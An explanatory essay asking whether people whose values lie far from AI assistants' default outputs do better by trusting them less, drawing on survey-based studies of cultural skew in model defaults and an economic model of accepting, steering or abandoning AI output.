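# Do users with atypical values get better outcomes from AI by trusting it less?

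## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. People bring them personal decisions as well as factual queries. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), for example, deals with subjective questions such as whether to apply for a job that feels like a stretch. A short request leaves out most of what matters to the user, so the assistant has to make assumptions about the rest. If those assumptions suit some people's values better than others', the obvious defence for the people they suit badly is to trust the assistant less, but it is less clear that this works.

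A woman who ranks her duty to her parents above her career asks an AI assistant whether to accept a job abroad. Her question is one line long and doesn't mention her family. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put almost the same dilemma to several models, but in that version the user explains that they are the eldest child, that their parents are ageing and need regular support, and that their younger siblings cannot manage alone.

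Part of the answer she needs is factual and would be the same for a colleague who would leave tomorrow: how the two countries will tax her salary, which visa she needs and what the pay is worth after rent. The rest depends on how she weighs the things she cares about. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such advice rarely comes down to finding one correct answer, because it trades some values against others. An assistant's choice of facts can also affect how she weighs her values, even if every fact is right. For example, it can tilt the answer by listing the salary bands and promotion prospects but leaving out what a live-in carer costs or whether the host country admits dependent parents.

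### Default output and value distance

The default output is what a model produces when the user has said nothing about her own preferences. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses the term in an economic model of people who work with an AI's help. When the three researchers had ChatGPT draft the paper's abstract without telling it their taste, the first attempt was functional and well written but too long and wordy for them. In the job case, the default might be a tidy list of pros and cons that ends by encouraging her to go and to visit home often.

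Value distance is how far a user's values lie from those the default output expresses. Her value distance is large if the default treats the move as her own business and her parents as a matter of logistics. She can narrow the gap by explaining herself, correcting the answer or rewriting it, and the effort this takes is the communication cost. The fidelity error is the gap that remains between the output she ends up with and the one she would have made herself.

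Distance is easier to define than to measure, partly because advice expresses values in both the recommendation and the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using the example of a parent who must choose between a promotion and time with the children. An adviser can share the parent's concern for family but reach the opposite decision, recommending the promotion because the money will provide for them. Or it can recommend family time for the sake of the parent's career, because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. For the woman with the job offer, the equivalents would be "go, and pay for a good carer" and "stay, your prospects here are better". An assistant that gives her the second answer agrees with her about this job, but because its reasons differ from hers, it may disagree with her widely on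 the next question.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. For the woman, trust is the expectation that the assistant will serve her goals, when she cannot yet tell whether it will. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the assistant produces or leaving it in place. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it.

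Trust and reliance can differ in either direction. A user may think poorly of an assistant and still follow its visa instructions, because the company wants a reply by Friday and she cannot afford an immigration lawyer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, allow for users like her, who have little trust in a system but have to rely on it. She may also expect excellent advice and never ask for it, because she thinks she should make the decision with her parents. Checking is also distinct from distrust, since a person who trusts an assistant may still look up its figures out of habit. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, treats verification as a routine compatible with trust. Trust is therefore hard to infer from a chat log. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sort users' replies into accepting, checking and challenging, and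 state explicitly that these labels describe visible acts, not private trust.

Philosophers mostly use "trust" and "reliance" differently from engineers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them count trust as a kind of reliance, though not mere reliance. The encyclopedia also describes Annette Baier's view that people can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by someone they merely relied on. In that sense, it is doubtful whether anyone trusts a chatbot. The engineering usage is more convenient here because researchers can ask people how much they trust an AI, record how much they rely on it, and check whether the two are correlated.

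Delegation means letting the AI decide or act without checking each step. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, contrast it with consultation, in which the user takes ideas from the AI but keeps the final decision. Park and colleagues use three steps, in which the AI advises the user, drafts a message for review, or acts on the user's behalf. The woman could ask the assistant whether to go, have it draft her reply to the company, or let it run the whole correspondence, including how hard to press for a later start date or for months of remote work from her parents' town. What she left unsaid matters more at that last step because, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes, vague instructions leave an agent more discretion over how it does the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a stricter definition that includes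 a transfer of responsibility and accountability, and also clarity of intent, which her one-line request would not provide.

Calibrated reliance means relying on the AI only where it serves the user better than her alternative. Over-reliance is accepting output she should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting output she should have accepted. Raees and Papangelis define both errors by whether the advice was correct, which works for the visa rules. No answer about parents and careers is correct for every user, so the test there has to be whether she would have done better, by her own standards, with whatever she would otherwise have used. That might be her own judgement, a sister or a lawyer. If it is a rushed guess on Thursday night, even an assistant whose defaults don't suit her could be worth consulting.

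She cannot reach calibrated reliance with a single level of trust in "the AI". Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust in particular functions of a system rather than in the system as a whole. If the assistant is good on tax and poor on filial duty, her trust should differ between the two. A record of reliable performance is a fair reason to trust it on tax. On the question of her parents, she also needs some reason to think that it is oriented towards her ends, which even a perfect record on tax does not give her. This second ground is closer to what Lee and See call purpose.

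### Three senses of "atypical"

A person's values can be rare in their own society, rare in humanity as a whole, or far from the model's default. A value can easily meet one of these descriptions and not the others, as survey answers about duty to parents show. In China, 62% of 3,036 people surveyed in 2018 agreed strongly that children have a duty to take care of an ill parent, and another 36% agreed (World Values Survey, 2023). In the Netherlands, about 12% of 2,145 people surveyed in 2022 agreed or agreed strongly, and 54% disagreed (World Values Survey, 2024). These percentages are unweighted, but no weighting would close a gap of that size.

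Someone can agree that the duty exists without ranking it above a career, so the figures don't show how many people are like the woman with the job offer. They suggest that her general outlook is common in China and unusual in the Netherlands. An outlook that nearly all of China's roughly 1.4 billion people share cannot be rare worldwide.

Values that are common among people can still be far from the model's. A model's default values need not match the midpoint of human opinion, because they depend on the text developers trained it on, the people who rated its answers and what the company wanted from it. A Chinese daughter with conventional views may therefore have a large value distance, while one who thinks grown children owe their parents nothing may find the assistant agreeable even though her view is unusual at home.

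Some theoretical work merges two of these senses: having rare preferences and having preferences far from the AI's. In Castro and colleagues' basic model, the AI's default output is the population's mean preference, so the users with the most unusual preferences are by construction also the furthest from the AI. They also consider a biased AI, in which case the most unusual users need not be the furthest from it. The argument for trusting AI less depends on the user's distance from the AI. Rarity matters to this argument only to the extent that it produces that distance or affects whether the user notices it.

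### Better than what, and by what standard

"Better outcomes" also needs a comparison. The woman might do better than she would have done if she had trusted the assistant more, or she might do better than users with typical values, meaning here values close to the default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outcomes are scored from 0 to 10. She gets a 4 if she trusts the assistant fully and a 6 if she is wary, while a colleague whose values are close to the default gets an 8 by taking the first answer. Wariness has helped her, but she is still two points behind him. When she rightly rejects an ill-fitting answer, she is back where she was before she asked, minus the time it took, while he has an answer he can use.

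The comparisons call for different evidence. Nobody can watch the same woman make the same decision at two levels of trust, so an experiment has to change how much people trust the AI and measure how their outcomes change. A survey that compares wary users with trusting ones will also reflect other differences between them, such as education or experience with the technology. Comparing the woman with her colleague is difficult because a 6 by her values and an 8 by his may not be on the same scale. A workable substitute is to compare how far each person's outcome falls short of what an assistant that fit them perfectly would have given them.

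The scores measure how well the result serves the user by her own considered values, minus the effort she puts in. Effort counts because it can offset the benefit. Castro and colleagues include it in their model, where a user's loss is the fidelity error plus the communication cost, and she does the task herself if that would make the loss smaller. Three evenings spent arguing with the assistant therefore count against the outcome, even if the final decision is the right one for her.

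Her considered values are those she would stand by once she knew the facts relevant to the decision and had some time to think. Judging outcomes by these values relies on a desire theory of well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* lists alongside hedonist and objective list theories. If an assistant talked her into going abroad and she was happy there, a hedonist might conclude that it had helped her, but by her considered values it helped only if she would endorse the change of mind on reflection.

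Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* describes a well-known weakness of desire theories, which is that people's actual preferences can be misinformed, so satisfying them may do people no good. An influential remedy is to go by what people would want if they were fully informed, but Sobel argues that this is unworkable. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes other remedies, one of which counts only desires about a life, or some part of it, as a whole. That suits the job case fairly well, since how much parents matter relative to a career is a preference of this kind. The modest version of "considered" requires much less than full information, perhaps only her father's diagnosis and the length of the contract. It does not settle every case, because five years abroad might change how she ranks her parents and her career, and neither ranking is obviously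 the real one.

### The argument for "yes"

The affirmative answer rests on four premises.

1. The defaults are skewed: default output lies closer to some people's values than to others'. The premise would be false if value distance turned out much the same for everyone, or if models adapted to each user so well that nothing of the default survived. Jeripity Venkata's finding that models' advice leans individualist, measured against local survey answers everywhere but Japan, is one reason to take it seriously.

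2. The people whom the defaults fit badly trust AI less. This fails if trust has no relation to value distance, or rises with it. Either could happen if users do not notice the misfit, or if their trust depends mainly on how well the assistant handles facts.

3. Their lower trust is better aimed, in that it falls on the output that would serve them badly and spares the rest. Finding that wary users doubt everything equally would refute this. A woman who distrusts the visa rules as much as the career advice has less trust than her colleague and no more discrimination.

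4. Better-aimed trust improves results, net of effort. The premise fails if people who doubt the right output go on using it anyway, if its framing shifts their thinking in spite of the doubt, or if the work of checking and correcting costs more than it saves.

Together, the four premises would show that she does better than she would if she trusted AI more, but not that she does as well as her colleague. If one of the premises is false, the effect on the argument depends on which one it is. If only the second is false, people far from the defaults don't trust AI less, but they might still gain if they did, so the affirmative answer becomes advice rather than a description of what happens. If the third is false, the advice to trust AI less is too crude to help, because these users can't tell which answers to doubt.

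## How far AI defaults lie from different people's values

Researchers mostly use opinion surveys to test the first premise, that the defaults are skewed, because they can ask a model the same questions word for word and compare its answers with those of the thousands of people already surveyed.

### How researchers measure the distance

Researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions from a survey of a representative sample, without telling it anything about the user. For each question, they find the distribution of the model's answers, either from the probability it assigns to each option or by asking many times and counting. They then calculate how far this distribution is from that of the human answers, and average this distance over many questions.

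Suppose a survey asks people whether a grown child should turn down a job abroad when ageing parents need help. With invented percentages, the answers might look like this:

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Country B | 5 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Model | 5 | 15 | 50 | 30 |

The usual measure, the Wasserstein distance, is based on the smallest number of options that answers must move, on average, to turn one row into another. It can be calculated from the running totals, which after the first three options are 40%, 80% and 95% in Country A and 5%, 20% and 70% for the model. The differences of 35, 60 and 25 points add up to 120, so the average answer has to move 1.2 options. An answer can move at most three options on this scale, so the distance is 1.2 divided by 3, or 0.40, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the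 maximum. For Country B, only the second running total differs from the model's, by 5 points, so the distance is about 0.02.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) scored alignment as the average over all questions of 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's and a group's answer distributions and N is the number of options. They chose this measure because survey options have an order. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", and simpler measures miss the difference.

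Comparing only the most common answers would be easier, but it can hide or exaggerate differences in opinion. In Bangladesh, "very bad" was still the most common answer about army rule in 2018, even though the share of people giving it had fallen from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026, *ChronoCulture*). *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) cautions that majority answers may make American party groups look further apart than their full answers do.

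Comparing full distributions has its own drawback, because a model that always gives the same answer cannot match a divided population. If the model in the table always answered "disagree", Country B's most common answer, its distance from Country B would still be 0.20. Some of any measured distance therefore comes from the model's uniformity rather than the direction of its values. For the first premise, the differences between groups matter more than the size of any one distance.

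### The founding studies

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was.

The models trained only on internet text were closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The OpenAI models also trained on human ratings were closer to the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. One of these, text-davinci-003, had an alignment score of 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people. The gap by income was smaller, with scores of 0.708 for people earning $100,000 or more and 0.692 for those earning under $30,000.

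Even liberals scored well below a perfect 1, partly because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates liberal opinion. So the model did match some groups better than others, but these differences were small compared with its distance from all of them.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries. They asked a model made by Anthropic 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even in these countries, people's answers sometimes differed widely from the model's. When asked to choose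 between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while about 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

The best-known study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), places AI models and countries on the same map of values. The map, developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condenses ten survey questions into two dimensions, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Self-expression here includes tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. Tao, Viberg and colleagues put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and measured each model's distance from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance was 2.42 units. It was 0.20 from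 Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan, 4.00 from Libya and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed more on tradition and religion.

Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as "an average human being". GPT-4o's answers placed it next to Finland on the map, but if it had followed the instruction accurately, they would have placed it near the middle.

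### What current models do

The pattern has held across several generations of models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, four Chinese models and one built for Arabic. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all landed in its self-expression half. Telling models to answer as someone with a particular job doesn't seem to move them out of this region. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models answer as people in 234 occupations, including accountants and nurses, and the answers generally stayed in a Western-leaning part of the map.

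Nguyen and Ahmad also give the strongest reason to distrust the models' exact positions. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, about as far as GPT-4o lay from the average country. They also compared the noise from rewording and random sampling with the spread between models, and found that the noise was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This makes it risky to claim that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Uruguay. These results weaken the general finding less, because on average both changes of tone pushed the models further towards self-expression and secular values.

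In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about comparing models. They asked twenty models to choose, in each case, between two defensible actions, and varied the role, topic, language and sampling settings. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models remained stable. Both results suggest treating a model's absolute position as approximate.

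*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, without the map. It compares the answers that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B gave to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of respondents in 13 countries. The average distances for the default answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model gave one answer per question, so even a well-chosen answer would have left some distance. Jordan, Egypt, India, China and Kenya were among the countries whose people differed visibly from the defaults on prominent social values.

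The label "Western" doesn't fit the skew in AI defaults on every subject. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026), in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast with a survey of 278,383 teachers. The models overestimated both how useful and how risky teachers find AI. A teacher with mild views on either question would be some distance from the models in any country.

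Using a different measure can reverse the finding that models are close to American values. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with the voting records of governments at the United Nations. On votes since 2000, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. They were closest to Russia by one measure and to China by another. This doesn't contradict the surveys, since a government's votes on resolutions are a poor guide to what its citizens think about divorce or religion. But it does mean that claims about closeness to American values should specify the topic.

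A lack of information about other countries is probably not the main cause of the skew. Saha and colleagues found that models can often predict a country's attitudes at one point in time but are poor at tracking change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports similar results for four current models. A model may be able to predict Jordanian attitudes accurately and still give typically Finnish answers when the prompt doesn't mention Jordan.

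### From survey answers to advice

People rarely ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire, and its answers there may not predict its advice, as Tao and colleagues said of their own map. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which the values a model expressed in a questionnaire were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with those in its free-text answers. A forced choice can also make a model look more committed than it would be in conversation. Didenko and colleagues report a spot check of GPT-4's free-text answers to value dilemmas, in which five of six favoured neither side.

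Jeripity Venkata studied something closer to ordinary use, advice on ten personal dilemmas for users from ten countries. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country's average answer to a related survey question, rescaled to the same range. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, 0.82 for India and 0.68 for Germany, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. About two thirds of the prompts named the user's country. Naming it tended to make the advice more collectivist, so the gap might be larger for a user who doesn't mention where she lives.

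The size of these gaps is uncertain. A rating of 3 for a piece of advice doesn't necessarily correspond to a 3 on a rescaled survey question, and some dilemmas are only loosely matched to their survey questions. For example, the dilemma about career and parents is paired with a question about authority. The differences between countries are more reliable, because an error in matching the scales would affect every country. The Japanese result may partly reflect the choice of questions, which include divorce and religion and make Japan look more individualist than the United States.

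Topic mattered as much as country. Compared with the surveys, the models were most individualist about women's careers after marriage (+1.85) and arranged marriage (about +1.8), but they were slightly more deferential than the surveys would suggest on whether to challenge a manager (−0.26). A single position on a cultural map would not have predicted this combination. The default can therefore be far from a user's values on marriage and quite close to them on office politics.

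### Chinese and Western models

Several studies suggest that Chinese models do not reliably suit users in China better than other models do. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with six countries on standard cultural dimensions. Five of the models were closest to the United States, and DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese company, was the closest of all. DeepSeek's models were also the furthest from China, by more than 40 points per dimension on average. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had models from the United States, Poland and China answer as various kinds of people. The small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese respondents.

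*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for budgets, based on how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided social spending for Spain and Germany. Claude and DeepSeek were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain, while GPT-4o differed most from the others.

There is evidence on the other side. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested models in their "native" languages and found that Qwen came close to Chinese values on every dimension, though DeepSeek again diverged on some. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model ErnieBot and concluded that the two express distinct cultural perspectives. Which Chinese model a person uses, and in which language, seems to matter more than the model's country of origin.

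*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) shows that differences between models' moral judgements can depend on the language used. In Mandarin, DeepSeek judged behaviour in dilemmas about institutions as less acceptable than four Western models did, with average ratings of 2.36 and 2.84 respectively. In English, the difference was about half as large. But on Mandarin dilemmas about personal relationships, DeepSeek was more permissive than the Western models. The researchers take this as a sign of content moderation in its Mandarin training rather than a general Chinese outlook.

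### The language of the prompt

The most thorough test of whether language changes a model's defaults uses written passages instead of multiple-choice answers. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in sixteen languages on fourteen political topics. For each combination, the model wrote passages in favour of a position, passages against it and neutral passages, and the researchers placed the neutral passages on a line between the two sides. If the "neutral" text about immigration is closer to the case for immigration in one language than in another, the model's default differs between those languages.

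Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model for only 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a user cannot learn a rule such as "Greek answers are more conservative". Most of the variation was not systematic. About 88% of the total occurred within the same model, language and topic, mainly because the requests were worded differently, so one reply is weak evidence of a model's default.

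Writing a prompt in Arabic or Hindi usually doesn't bring the default closer to the people who speak the language. Durmus and colleagues found that questions in Russian still produced answers closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. When Wedgwood and colleagues translated their questions, the distance rose from 0.337 to 0.341 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.311 to 0.345 for Qwen. Only Gemini moved slightly closer. Amayuelas and colleagues found no link beyond chance between the shifts in their data and the cultural values of the languages' speakers.

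Mental health is a partial exception. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that, given the same description of a friend's troubles, models judged the depression more severe and gave more advice to see a therapist in English than in Chinese. This matches how culture shapes people's own answers. In Jeripity Venkata's data, with the country held constant, using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist but Gemini's more individualist. The woman with the job offer could get different defaults by asking in two languages, and she would have no easy way of knowing which is closer to her values.

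### Differences within a country

National comparisons miss people whose values are far from the default even though their country is close to it. In the American data of Santurkar and colleagues, people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services were far from all nine models. One likely reason is who rated the answers during training. OpenAI reported almost no raters over 65 for an earlier model. The models tested dated from 2022 and early 2023, so these gaps may be much larger or smaller now.

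Models also represent the health attitudes of internet users, and of people with more education and income, more faithfully than those of others, according to *Implicit bias in digital health*. An older villager in India may therefore be far from the default both as an Indian and as someone with little presence online.

Models can also be a poor fit for groups that appear often in their training data. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to say, as European Americans or Latin Americans, which emotions they would express. In the human study, European Americans expressed emotions such as pride more strongly than emotions that bind people together, such as friendly feelings. All six models gave the reverse pattern. Their answers also varied much less than people's, so they failed to reflect unusual people in either group.

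The political distance between a model and a user also varies by topic. Santurkar and colleagues found that even the models closest to liberals overall aligned with conservatives on religion. A conservative user might therefore be served well on one subject and badly on another, and she couldn't tell which from her party alone.

### Why an average says little about one person

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging a country's answers leaves out the variety of opinion within it. In the invented survey, Country B as a whole is only 0.02 from the model, but someone there who agrees strongly that the child should stay is 0.68 from it, further than Country A's average of 0.40. Someone in Country A who disagrees is 0.18 from the model.

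The Netherlands was the closest country to GPT-4-turbo on Tao and colleagues' map, at 0.21 units. But a Dutch woman who belongs to the minority that believes in a duty to care for ill parents may be far from the default when she asks about that duty, even though judging by national averages would place her among the best-served users.

More detailed demographic categories are of limited help in predicting a person's judgements. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Hu and Collier's finding that characteristics such as sex, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements in most of the subjective tasks they examined. The studies support the premise that defaults are closer to some groups' values than to others', but a particular user can't learn from them how far she is from the default.

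### What developers say the default should be

A gap between a model and public opinion isn't automatically a fault. Santurkar and colleagues note that a model that matched people perfectly would also copy their prejudices, and no single default can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Developers mostly aim for balance instead. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be even-handed on political questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, makes an objective point of view the default.

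Balance is easier to define for a debate about immigration than for personal advice. If the assistant presents the woman's parents as one consideration among several, a reader in Amsterdam may find that neutral, but someone who thinks that duty to parents comes first will see it as taking a side.

Stated aims also don't guarantee results. Anthropic trained the model in Durmus and colleagues' study on principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers were still closest to those of Americans and people in a few other countries. More recently, Amayuelas and colleagues used Anthropic's procedure for checking even-handedness, in which another model judges whether an assistant helps both sides of an argument equally well. They applied it to 12,318 pairs of passages and found 14.5% of them uneven. Other judge models rated fewer pairs uneven, with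 the lowest figure just under 3%, but they agreed that the problem was concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change. All eleven models favoured the same side, so a user on the other side could not avoid the problem by switching between them.

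## How much a user should rely on an AI whose defaults do not fit

A user who can't find an AI that shares her leanings can accept the default answer, spend time adjusting it to what she wants, or do the job without AI. Castro and colleagues' model quantifies what she loses with each choice. It is useful here because it separates relying on the default from relying on the AI. People usually conflate the two when they talk about "trusting AI less".

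### How the model works

Each user's preference about a task is a point on a line. The line might stand for the length of an abstract, the political slant of an article or, for the woman with the job offer, how much weight the advice gives to her parents. Preferences across the population follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The AI starts with an accurate estimate of that curve but no information about where a particular user falls on it. If a user says nothing about herself, the AI's best guess is the average, so that is the default output.

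Whatever she does say reaches the AI as a signal, which is her true preference plus some random error. The error is large if she types one line, and small if she explains her circumstances, gives examples and edits the draft. The AI combines this signal with its picture of the population using Bayes' rule, which in this case amounts to a weighted average:

output = (1 − x) × signal + x × default

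The default has weight x, which is 1 if the user says nothing and shrinks towards 0 as she becomes more precise. She in effect chooses x when she decides how much effort to put in.

In the model, her fidelity error is an expected squared gap with two parts. The remaining pull of the default contributes x²d², where d is her distance from the default in standard deviations of the population, and the noise in her signal contributes x(1 − x).

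The communication cost is λ times the amount of information she conveys, or −(λ/2) ln x. The parameter λ is the minimum gain in fidelity that makes a unit of effort worthwhile. It is high for a journalist on a deadline and low for a novelist who cares about every sentence. Conveying a preference exactly would take an infinite amount of information, so a user who works with the AI never fully removes the default's influence.

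Adding these up gives her loss from using the AI:

loss = x + x²(d² − 1) − (λ/2) ln x

She picks the x that minimizes this. She can also work without AI, which produces exactly what she wants but takes a fixed amount of time and effort, Γ. If even her smallest loss with the AI is above Γ, she works alone.

### Accept, steer or leave

In the paper's first proposition, users' behavior depends on their distance from the AI's default. Those close to the default accept it and tell the AI nothing about themselves. Beyond a certain distance, users start to steer the AI, and they share more information the further away they are. Beyond a second, larger distance, users do the task by hand because getting a satisfactory result from the AI would take more work. Loss rises with distance until users stop using the AI, then stays flat at Γ.

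Castro and colleagues illustrate this with λ = 1 and Γ = 1.4. The losses below are calculated from the paper's formulas with these values and a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance from the default | Accept the default | Steer as well as possible | Work without AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | no gain | 1.40 | accept |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | no gain | 1.40 | accept |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.40 | steer |
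| 2 | 4.00 | 1.12 | 1.40 | steer |
| 3 | 9.00 | 1.28 | 1.40 | steer |
| 5 | 25.00 | 1.49 | 1.40 | work alone |

Steering the AI becomes worthwhile when a user's values are a distance of about 0.87 from the default, and giving up AI becomes worthwhile at about 4.05. If people's values follow a bell curve, about 61% of people are within the first distance and do best by accepting the default. Nearly all the others do best by steering, and only about one person in 20,000 is far enough away to do better without AI.

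A user at distance 2 does best by reducing the default's weight to 22%, compared with 100% if she accepted it. Her loss is then 1.12, of which 0.36 comes from the remaining mismatch and 0.76 from the effort of explaining herself. Steering remains worthwhile at larger distances because each halving of the default's weight takes the same effort, about 0.35, while the loss from accepting the default grows with the square of the distance.

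In the model, users whose values are far from the AI's defaults do get much better outcomes by trusting those defaults less. But this usually means working with the AI more, and the model favors giving up the AI only in extreme cases.

A user who responds to the advice "trust AI less" by no longer using AI may end up better or worse off, depending on how far her values are from the default. At distance 2, leaving gives her a loss of 1.4, compared with 4.0 if she accepts the default and 1.12 if she steers the AI. At distance 0.8, leaving more than doubles her loss, from 0.64 to 1.4. Leaving beats accepting the default only for people more than about 1.18 from it, roughly a quarter of the population. A user at distance 1 has a noticeable mismatch with the AI, but if she is unwilling to steer it, she still does better by accepting the default than by leaving.

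Even with steering, a user with unusual preferences gains less from the AI than users with common ones. The AI's benefit over working alone is 1.15 for a person at distance 0.5 but only 0.28 for a person at distance 2. In the job case, the colleague who takes the first answer gets most of the benefit the AI can offer, while the woman who argues with it all evening does only modestly better than if she had thought it through herself.

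The second proposition is that, on average, a user's output is no further from the population's average than her own preference is, and for almost everyone who uses the AI it is strictly closer. For a user at distance 2, the steered output lies on average at about 1.57. Output differs most from preference for users just inside the first threshold, rather than for the most unusual users. These users accept the default because it is good enough, and at a distance of 0.87 their fidelity error is 0.75, about twice that of the user at distance 2. This pull toward the average is the source of the homogenisation that the paper follows through later generations of models.

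### Defaults that lean, and defaults that ignore outliers

The survey evidence suggests that real defaults differ from the average of humanity, and Castro and colleagues allow for this by including two kinds of bias.

If an AI has a directional bias, its estimate of the average user is off to one side, and each user's distance is measured from that estimate. By the same formulas, the loss for the person at distance 2 falls from 1.12 to 1.01 if the default moves half a unit towards her, and rises to 1.21 if it moves half a unit away. A small directional bias hardly changes the average loss, because people on one side gain about as much as people on the other side lose, so the average is a bad guide to whether the bias matters to anyone.

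Such a bias also affects what people produce, even though many of them try to correct it. Users who accept the default take on all of the bias. Steering the AI counters some of it, and if everyone uses the AI, steering counters more when communicating with the AI takes less effort.

An AI with a censoring bias has too narrow a picture of the population, for example because its developers filtered unusual views out of the training data. An unusual request then looks more like noise, so the AI gives it less weight. This worry is realistic, given how little variety Bhattacharyya and colleagues found in models' answers.

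Suppose the AI underestimates the variance of preferences by half. In the model, the person at distance 2 then loses 1.32 instead of 1.12, even when she steers as well as she can. The person at distance 0.8 still loses 0.64, because she accepts the default either way. The distance at which leaving makes sense drops from 4.05 to about 2.4, so leaving makes sense for nearly one person in 50 instead of one in 20,000.

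According to the paper, people with common preferences gain almost nothing from censoring unusual ones. If everyone uses the AI, making the opposite error and training it to over-represent unusual preferences slightly lowers the average loss, because the AI becomes more responsive to the people trying to steer it.

### Where the assumptions matter

The most demanding assumption is that users know the default and can therefore tell how far they are from it. Castro and colleagues defend this as a way to show that the problems arise even when users understand the AI perfectly, and they concede that it suits experienced users best. It is too generous for most people, who can't work out their distance from the default using survey averages or a single reply.

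Suppose a user doesn't know whether she is at distance 0.8 or 2. If she accepts the default, her loss is 0.64 if she is near and 4.0 if she is far. If she steers as though she were far, her loss is 0.96 if she is near and 1.12 if she is far. Steering is therefore better on average than accepting the default once she puts the chance of being far above about 10%. Working without AI gives a loss of 1.4 in either case, which is always worse than steering. In this model, some precautionary effort makes sense when she is unsure, because explaining herself needlessly is a smaller mistake than accepting an answer that doesn't fit.

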